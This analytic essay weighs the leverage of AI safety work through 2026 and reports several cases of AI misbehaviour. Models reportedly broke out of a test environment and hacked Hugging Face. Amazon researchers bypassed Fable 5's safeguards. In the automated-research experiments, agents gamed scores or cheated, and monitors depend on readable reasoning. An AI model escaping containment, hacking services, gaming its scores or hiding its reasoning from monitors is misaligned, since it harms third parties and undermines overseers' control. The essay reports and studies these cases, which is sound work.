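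The July 2026 text keeps a conditional version of the pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries it most, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

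The drafters had foreseen this problem. In 2023, METR suggested that a policy could let a company continue scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, provided the company openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its commitments in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. Anthropic used neither route. It removed the unconditional promise in advance, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

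People still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its framing in 2023 and had since joined Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out in the comments that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses at the time. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The critic also argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic did have that power, because the board that adopted the pause could also remove it. But breaking such a promise may still hurt the company, and this one seems to have given Anthropic's engineers a deadline for the level 3 safeguards.

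Anthropic has tightened some parts of the policy as well. It now publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months and requires outside review of the reports in some circumstances. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers. These are disclosure duties, like those in SB 53, and they don't require the company to stop anything.

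Legislators can weaken even a binding law before it takes effect by delaying its duties, without removing any of its articles. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The high-risk duties are separate from those for general-purpose models, so the delay doesn't show that the code of practice has weakened.

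The form of the early standard has therefore lasted much better than its strictness. Published thresholds, tests and safeguards have so far survived a veto in California, a change of president and nine versions of Anthropic's own policy. The unconditional pause lasted 29 months. The formula from the first section therefore needs separate estimates of the chance of lasting for the framework and the pause, and a judgement about which provides more of the value. If only a pause would prevent a disaster, the parts that have lasted would not be enough.

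### Openings after a crisis

The best argument for acting late is that political resistance sometimes collapses. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and governments have far less money and expertise than the companies. They think a serious AI crisis could briefly change this. If so, it would be a partial exception to the Collingridge dilemma, because control that had become too difficult would be easy again for a short time.

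After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments agreed to safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped more than $2 trillion from asset values. It led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to stricter international rules on how much capital banks must hold. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in one day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to few new international rules.

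The study treats COVID-19 as a warning. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million, yet governments mostly improvised separately, and the agreement they later adopted has large gaps and non-binding parts. Governments coordinated better in the financial crisis, which the study attributes to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly agreed on its causes, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast. In the pandemic, governments argued about the origin of the disease and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

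Three main cases are too few to show which conditions matter, especially when the researchers already knew how each one turned out. An AI crisis might also look more like the pandemic than the crash. If a model made by one American company caused a disaster, the harm might fall unevenly and governments might well argue about the cause.

Growing capability does not seem to create these openings by itself. Anthropic wrote in its February review that government action on safety was "not something that is happening organically" as AI became more capable. The US government intervened in the release of some models later in 2026, but it used export controls, not any of the standards described here. Someone who waits for a better moment may therefore never get one, or may get one that nobody can use.

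Crises also increase the value of early work. The chance to act passes as attention moves on, so officials tend to use whatever text and institutions they already have. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, written in modules so that negotiators can adapt them to whatever crisis occurs. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cuts the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials and others had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to agree. No sudden disaster produced that willingness, so the case is better evidence for preparing drafts than for waiting for a crisis.

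Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a usable crisis in the next five years. During it, officials would have a 10% chance of passing a good agreement without a draft and a 25% chance with one. Writing the draft now therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a good agreement, or about 2.3 points if the draft fits only half of the possible crises. Once a suitable crisis has begun, an official who puts the draft forward when nobody else would have adds the full 15 points, in perhaps a few weeks of work. That leverage depends on somebody having written the draft earlier. Each person's work may have been necessary for the agreement to pass, so adding their effects together would count the same gain twice.

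Someone can write the draft now, even though nobody knows who will be in office when the crisis comes. A responsible scaling policy can serve as such a draft. METR wrote in 2023 that companies' experience, and the people who had gained it, would be valuable to later regulators. In 2026, a commenter who appears to work at METR gave a similar reason for continuing its research, which was that political will might one day be much higher and somebody would have to direct it well.

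### Whether the standards spread because they were cheap

If companies adopted the early standards because they required little of them, the standards may have changed little. What was copied is consistent with this. All twelve companies accepted oversight and a procedure for changing their policies, but fewer accepted conditions for halting development. California's legislators kept the published framework and left out the pause. Anthropic found its level 3 protections manageable, but expected that some protections at higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that described RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached those higher levels.

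The objection seems right about the pause. The promise was easy to keep while no model was near the thresholds, but it did not last once it looked likely to become hard to keep. People who valued the policy in 2023 mainly for its pause overestimated how long an early commitment would last when those who made it could revise it alone.

That argument is weaker when applied to the framework itself. Six of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, had still published no framework by December 2025, so not every company would have adopted even an undemanding standard anyway. Once most leading companies had frameworks, legislators could require them with little opposition, and then add incident reports, whistleblower protections and fines. A later legislature could add minimum standards to the same structure with a short amendment. But a weak law might also satisfy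 the demand for action and make a stronger one harder to pass. Nothing that has happened since 2023 settles which effect is larger.

How much leverage the early standard had also depends on whose effort is counted. METR named three people for the main work on the idea, and probably a few dozen turned it into Anthropic's first policy. But the plan also needed tests, and many people went to work on them. In the discussion of version 3.0, one commenter estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had moved into plans of this kind. Others thought this was too high, and the METR commenter noted that only two or three of METR's staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical safety. If the 60% estimate is roughly right, the benefits of these plans have to be weighed against what those people would otherwise have achieved, perhaps by campaigning for direct limits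 on training. The commenter who gave the estimate had favoured such limits in 2023, though Karnofsky saw roughly no political appetite for them. The first few months of drafting could then have had very high leverage even if the much larger programme that followed did not.

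## Pausing or withholding a model, and what other actors undo

Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause partly because it expected competitors to carry on without it. Other people can shrink the effect of any safety decision in two ways. They may have been about to do the same thing anyway, so the decision changes only who does it or how soon. They may also react in ways that offset the decision, as when a rival takes the customers that a cautious company turned away.

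Suppose a new safety test prevents ten accidents before something better replaces it. If another team would have published an equally good test halfway through that period, the first team's test prevents only five accidents that would otherwise have happened. If the test also makes companies confident enough to release riskier models, and these cause two more accidents, the net reduction is three. In the first section's formula, the "share not undone by others" is then 30%. People can estimate the first loss by finding out what others already plan to do. The second is harder because it depends on reactions that haven't happened yet.

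### When a company would have paid for the work anyway

Companies would do some safety work even if nobody urged them to, because it protects their reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. According to a 2026 economic argument, a company will fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for some of the same work, the company has less of it to fund and moves some of its own money to capabilities.

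A simple model shows how large this displacement could be. Suppose the benefits of safety and of capabilities each grow with the logarithm of spending, and a company with budget *M* would spend a share *a* of it on safety without outside help. If outsiders provide equivalent safety work worth *x*, the company chooses its own safety spending *s* to maximize *a* ln(*s* + *x*) + (1 − *a*) ln(*M* − *s*). Total safety work, *s* + *x*, is then *a*(*M* + *x*). In effect, the company treats the outside work as an addition to its general budget, so total safety work rises by only *ax*.

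With a budget of $1 billion and a safety share of 5%, the company would spend $50 million on safety. If a charity adds $20 million of equivalent work, the company cuts its own spending to $31 million. Total safety work rises by $1 million, and spending on capabilities rises by $19 million. Similar reasoning applies to a researcher who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway.

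This result holds only if the outside work is a close substitute for the company's own. Few companies would pay for theoretical research with no use in products, or for ways to verify that countries are obeying a treaty, so outside work in these areas displaces little company spending. In the example, displacement also stops once outsiders provide about $53 million, because the company then has no safety budget left to cut.

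Some safety work even makes other safety work more cost-effective. If researchers publish a monitor that catches twice as many dangerous actions per dollar, a company may decide to do more monitoring. Companies also have mixed motives, and a researcher who worries about catastrophes may notice problems that a replacement hired to improve a safety score would leave alone.

The model also holds commercial incentives fixed. Laws, liability rules and customers' fears affect how much safety is profitable for a company, so someone who changes them shifts the balance itself. Companies may respond with more lobbying, but that costs money and may not work. Nobody has backed the argument with measurements of displacement, so the 95% in the example rests only on strong assumptions.

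A developer can also offset safety work by building something more dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation* models a laboratory that chooses how much capability to aim for given the safety work available. The extra capability can cancel some or all of the safety benefit, or even increase the risk overall. That increase can happen even if people at the laboratory would rather have no advanced AI than a catastrophe.

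For example, suppose the risk of a serious accident is 10%, rises in proportion to capability and falls in proportion to safety work. Doubling the safety work cuts the risk to 5% if capability stays the same. If the developer responds by increasing capability by half, the risk is 7.5%. Doubling capability brings the risk back to 10%, and tripling it raises the risk to 15%.

A related argument is that preventing small incidents may delay the response that would have prevented a large one. Incidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. As incidents become rarer, the alarm fades and the effort falls again. Taken to its conclusion, this argument would favour holding back some protections until systems are dangerous enough to need them. That would be reckless, because the incidents themselves hurt people and the first large one may not be recoverable. Governments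 may also respond badly, as many did to COVID-19.

### A larger field and a smaller share

Crowding lowers a person's leverage even if nobody reacts to their work. Under the logarithmic returns described in the first section, another person-year is worth about a tenth as much in a field ten times as large.

The AI safety field has grown by roughly that factor. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety, a figure quoted in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If that growth of about 40% a year continued, there would be about 1,500 in 2026.

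Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people in technical research grew from about 300 to 600, while the number in other work, such as policy, grew from about 100 to 500. If each is treated as a separate problem with logarithmic returns, the value of an additional year of work fell by half in technical research and by four fifths in non-technical work. Non-technical work was much less crowded than technical research in 2022, but there was little difference by 2025.

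These comparisons depend heavily on who counts as part of the field. Many academics work on verifying, controlling or explaining AI systems without calling it AI safety. If there had been 1,000 of them throughout, the number of people doing relevant work would have grown from 1,100 in 2017 to 2,100 in 2025. The value of one more person-year would then have fallen by about half, rather than by ten elevenths. Someone who expects a large penalty for arriving late should therefore check whether the early field was as small as it looked.

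Crowding also makes the next person's contribution smaller than the field's average per person. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. If returns are logarithmic, counted from the first person, doubling the field from 500 to 1,000 increases the total benefit by only 11%, so a newcomer who claimed an average share of the field's success would be claiming far too much.

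### OpenAI's delay of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four sizes over nine months: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

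By then, others had reproduced the largest version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, did it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reused much of the code and many of the settings from Grover, a similar model. They published their weights after OpenAI's August release, so the nine-month delay kept a model of this size from the public for six to nine months.

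The Brown group argued that many other people could also copy the model and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. The first argument is dangerous as a general rule, because if everyone who can copy a withheld model assumes that somebody else will publish it, somebody will, even if most of them would have preferred that nobody did. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who wrote about his own copy in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, had meant to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group's release was still enough to undo the delay.

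The delay may not have prevented much harm. OpenAI watched public forums and found some talk of misuse but very little action. It thought media attention to the announcement had prompted the talk, which had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues warned that skilled criminals and governments would be harder to observe. They also accepted that withholding the largest model could not stop a motivated group from building its own.

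OpenAI's example may have had more effect than the delay itself. The researchers behind Grover released it in steps, Hugging Face held back some of its models, and Salesforce published an analysis of social effects with its own model. OpenAI had talked to several of these groups, though some might have been cautious anyway. Staged release remained a recommended practice, but it works only while the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service.

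Two students could undo OpenAI's decision to withhold a model in 2019 because copying it cost about as much as a car. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which leaves far fewer people able to undo such a decision, and most of them are competitors with a strong commercial reason to try. A later decision to withhold a model may therefore last longer than OpenAI's did if the developer has a large lead, but without one, competitors may undo it almost immediately.

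### The pause of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research and product work continued. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

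On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and required staff to run the model in more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

OpenAI later published figures on how this affected its reinforcement learning. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

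The change in the total follows from these three numbers. If Astra's earlier allocation was 100 units, it lost 59.2. The other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units. This was a rise of 17.2%, so they must have started with about 293 units.

| Models | Units before | Units after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 100.0 | 40.8 | −59.2% |
| Other classes | 292.6 | 342.9 | +17.2% |
| Total | 392.6 | 383.7 | −2.3% |

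So the total fell by only about 2%, and researchers told OpenAI they were finding other uses for the computing power. Restricting one model therefore did very little to slow reinforcement learning across the company. Lessons from experiments on other models may also help researchers train Astra's successors. Slowing research in general would require limiting the total amount of computing, or what people may do with it.

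The restrictions could still have made OpenAI safer. They were meant to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities in a secure environment, and an hour of computing on a weaker model carries less of that risk. The figures can't show how far risk fell, because they measure chips, not the chance or severity of an accident. They also cover only one week and start from a level the July restrictions had already lowered. Most Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so some of the work that later stopped may have been safety work.

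Competitors could have offset the pause as well. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival doesn't change pace. A two-week pause delays the most capable model in the world by two weeks. A six-month pause delays it by only three months, because the rival then takes the lead. If the company is already behind, pausing doesn't delay the frontier at all. Rivals may also speed up because they see an opening, or slow down because the pause has made caution easier to defend.

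*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agree on shared standards, which he thinks should become mandatory. If every developer slowed down, no rival would offset the effect, but getting many companies to agree takes far more work than a decision by one. Pachocki also argues that the need to build defences is the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this circular because it proposes more powerful AI as the answer to powerful AI.

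The pause probably mattered more for what OpenAI built around that time than for the training it gave up. The company began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-based testing for models at least as capable as its Sol model. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives the staff on duty more direct power over a training run than most outside critics have.

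Monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. This ongoing use is a safety tax, the extra investment needed to keep a system of a given capability acceptably safe, and OpenAI could later stop monitoring to avoid it. The company also had strong commercial reasons to improve security after hacking other organisations, so it might have built much of this regardless of who argued for it. Astra's release began in early September, about a month after the restrictions.

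### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Governments can hold back a model even when its developer wants to sell it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected cyber defence partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

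Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the withdrawal removed very little of the ability that had worried officials, because people could get it elsewhere.

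Customers who used Fable 5 for other purposes had substitutes too. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that a panel of three cheaper models came within one percentage point of Fable 5 in a test on 100 research tasks.

The order had more effect on what Anthropic did next. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff for joint research, and computing power for official tests. Some of these commitments extended work the two had already been doing for almost two years.

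The order probably influenced OpenAI as well. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to making this "the long-term default". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, dated the general release to 9 July. The request therefore delayed the release by 13 days, without any formal order against OpenAI.

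An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise a licensing system, but critics on different sides of American politics concluded that one now existed in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion. The government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for testing models in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covered or who could see it.

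A small number of officials made two leading models unavailable on the day of the order and probably changed a competitor's plans two weeks later. Few safety decisions have changed so much with so little effort. But leverage also depends on how likely the decision is to be right, and officials who can stop a dangerous model in an afternoon can also stop a safe one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but calls this system arbitrary. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but distrusts an administration that was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

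Their power also depended on Anthropic's earlier choice to keep the weights of both models on computers it controlled, which allowed it to obey the order. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order three days later could not have recalled them.

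### Whether fewer people now decide

The release of a leading American model now seems to depend on fewer people than it did in 2019. A small group at OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-2, but two students could undo the effect of that decision. The release of GPT-5.6 depended mainly on OpenAI's leaders and the officials who asked them to wait. Neither outside researchers nor Congress had any formal part in that decision.

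Anthropic's ownership shows the same pattern inside a company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. On almost every other matter, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They keep this majority even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

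Shareholders don't usually vote on whether to release a model, so this mainly prevents investors from forcing the company to change course. That could protect a careless decision as well as a costly pause from shareholders who object. If a single founder's support can settle a disagreement among the seven, the few people in a position to persuade that founder may have more leverage in an hour than an outside campaign has in years.

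Other decisions have involved more people. More than 1,000 interested parties contributed to the EU's code of practice, and anyone with suitable computers can run the best open-weight models without asking their developers. In the United States, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and let courts review any restriction on a model. If Congress agreed, more people would share the authority that a few officials now exercise. Authority is therefore most clearly concentrated over releases of the most capable closed models, and that concentration rests on executive practice that a later government could change.

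Even when authority is concentrated in a few officials and company leaders, they rely on tests, drafts and advice from other people, so a researcher can still affect a decision without having a vote on it. But that researcher now competes with more people for the attention of a small group.

### Staying at a frontier company or leaving it

Employees have more access to that group than outsiders do, and some gave up that access by resigning in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken".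 OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), urging all safety-minded staff at these companies to leave.

The economic argument about safety budgets gives this advice some support. If a replacement would do 80% as much good in a routine safety job, only a fifth of the job's value is lost when someone leaves. A public warning, or a year spent on work that no company would fund, could easily be worth more. But if the company would drop a researcher's project without them, all of the project's value is lost when they leave. The case for leaving is also weaker if many people follow the advice, because each replacement may be harder to find and may care less about catastrophes than the person who left.

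Access to models is another reason to stay. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a researcher named Krueger says many of his colleagues feel they have to be in industry to study the most advanced systems. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. So the argument is good for someone who can examine an unreleased model or who is on duty when a monitor raises an alarm, but much weaker for an employee with neither kind of access.

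Resignations attract attention partly because they are rare and the person leaving has seen things the public hasn't. Attention to AI risk surged in September, though that summer's incidents may have contributed as much as Coxon did. The tenth resignation would probably get less notice than the first unless it came with new information. A person can resign only once, and afterwards gradually loses the inside knowledge that made the warning credible.

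Threatening to quit may become less effective as AI systems take over more of a company's research. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing about three workdays of research for every workday done by a human, and managers there may soon find it easier to do without an unhappy researcher. If so, staff who hope to bargain for a safety rule by threatening to leave together would do better to try before their work becomes easy to replace.

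## What automated researchers have achieved in safety work

AI agents have started to take over some safety research. The most detailed evidence of how well they do it comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. The researchers chose the problems in both experiments partly because a computer could score each attempt, which is unusual in safety research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

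If AI systems become much more capable than people, developers will have to train them with feedback from people who can't always tell good work from bad. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the advanced system. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains that in the April experiment, the weak model had to teach the stronger one which of two chat responses is better. The weak model makes many mistakes in its labels, and the stronger one should learn from the labels without copying the mistakes.

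Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student taught by the weak model − weak teacher) ÷ (student taught with correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher labels 60% of the pairs correctly, and the student would get 80% right if it were trained on correct labels. If the student gets 70% right when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

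Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose a method, train the student, and send the student's answers to a server for scoring. The agents also shared their findings and code. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, including computing power.

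One of the agents' ideas, which scored 0.75, used the student's internal representations of the examples. If the teacher labels one example differently from others that the student represents in a similar way, that label is more likely to be wrong. The method trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels fitted best. The researchers thought people might not have come up with this idea, though they found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive.

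The people and the agents did not work under equal conditions. Two people worked eight hours a day for a week, or 112 hours in total, and they were adjusting old methods, which the agents then had as a starting point. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers in its August study, the people's time would have cost $16,800. So the agents achieved far more for a similar amount of money, but nobody knows what people would have achieved with 800 hours.

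The score of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked and keep whichever did best on the same test. Their methods' results on new material are a better check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human result. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

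The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found an improvement of half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers also tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences. The agents' better ideas might therefore still work on a commercial model, but the result supports the researchers' view that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

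In this experiment, a few sentences of human guidance made a large difference to what the agents produced in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse.

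### Ten known failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to repair models that behave badly in familiar ways. They chose ten such failures and small open models that showed them. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any material from the tests.

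Three to five public tests measured each failure. On each test, a method's result was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

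| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
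| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
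| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the results better.

For each failure, the researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on this hidden test in all ten cases. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used an auditing tool called Petri to simulate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the repaired models did better for almost every failure. The Petri results are the most convincing because the researchers had used the hidden tests, but not Petri, to choose which methods to examine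 further.

When agents worked towards a single test, their methods did not carry over to other tests. The decision to use several tests for each failure therefore strongly affected whether the agents found real repairs.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours.

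In Anthropic's deception example, the agents' best methods from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, while all six human ideas closed an average of 20%. Comparing only the best from each side, the agents' method did about 20% better than the human idea.

Part of that advantage came from the number of attempts. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while people contributed 30 ideas in total, or about four per failure. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and agents' ideas are no better on average than people's, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four only about 1.0. Agents could therefore outperform people without having better judgement, as long as someone had built a test that could pick out the best attempt.

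The attempts were also cheap. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $128, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped a lot in April. The August agents ran on a stronger model and began by reading a survey of earlier research, and either change might explain the difference. For problems like these, suggesting which method to try seems to have become much less useful between April and August.

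### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Developers may one day want to use a model they trust to train a more capable successor. To test whether this could work, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only a small part of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse. It could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested.

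In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, from simple templates and public data.

This is an impressive result for less than three days of work, but it looks better than it is for three reasons. Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the Petri score that the researchers used for the comparison, while Anthropic's own training also had to deal with problems outside these ten. The two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on a general index), so the trial provides little evidence about a much stronger successor. And nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that developers often do on other tasks. The earlier experiments on training about a charter showed that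 good behaviour from one stage of training can be lost through small errors in the next.

### Cheating

An agent can sometimes get a high score without solving the problem. After the August runs, a monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported, though one ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. In April, agents had also tried to game the scoring in ways that no researcher predicted, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

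The true rate may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. This will be less reassuring if written reasoning becomes less informative, as it already has in GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

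The rate of cheating also depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The ten failures in the August study all had partial remedies in published research. An unsolved safety problem may have no solution that an agent can find, which would make it more like the impossible tasks than like those ten failures.

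### How much research agents do inside the companies

Company figures show that this kind of work has spread beyond experiments. Before June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure running time, and an agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful.

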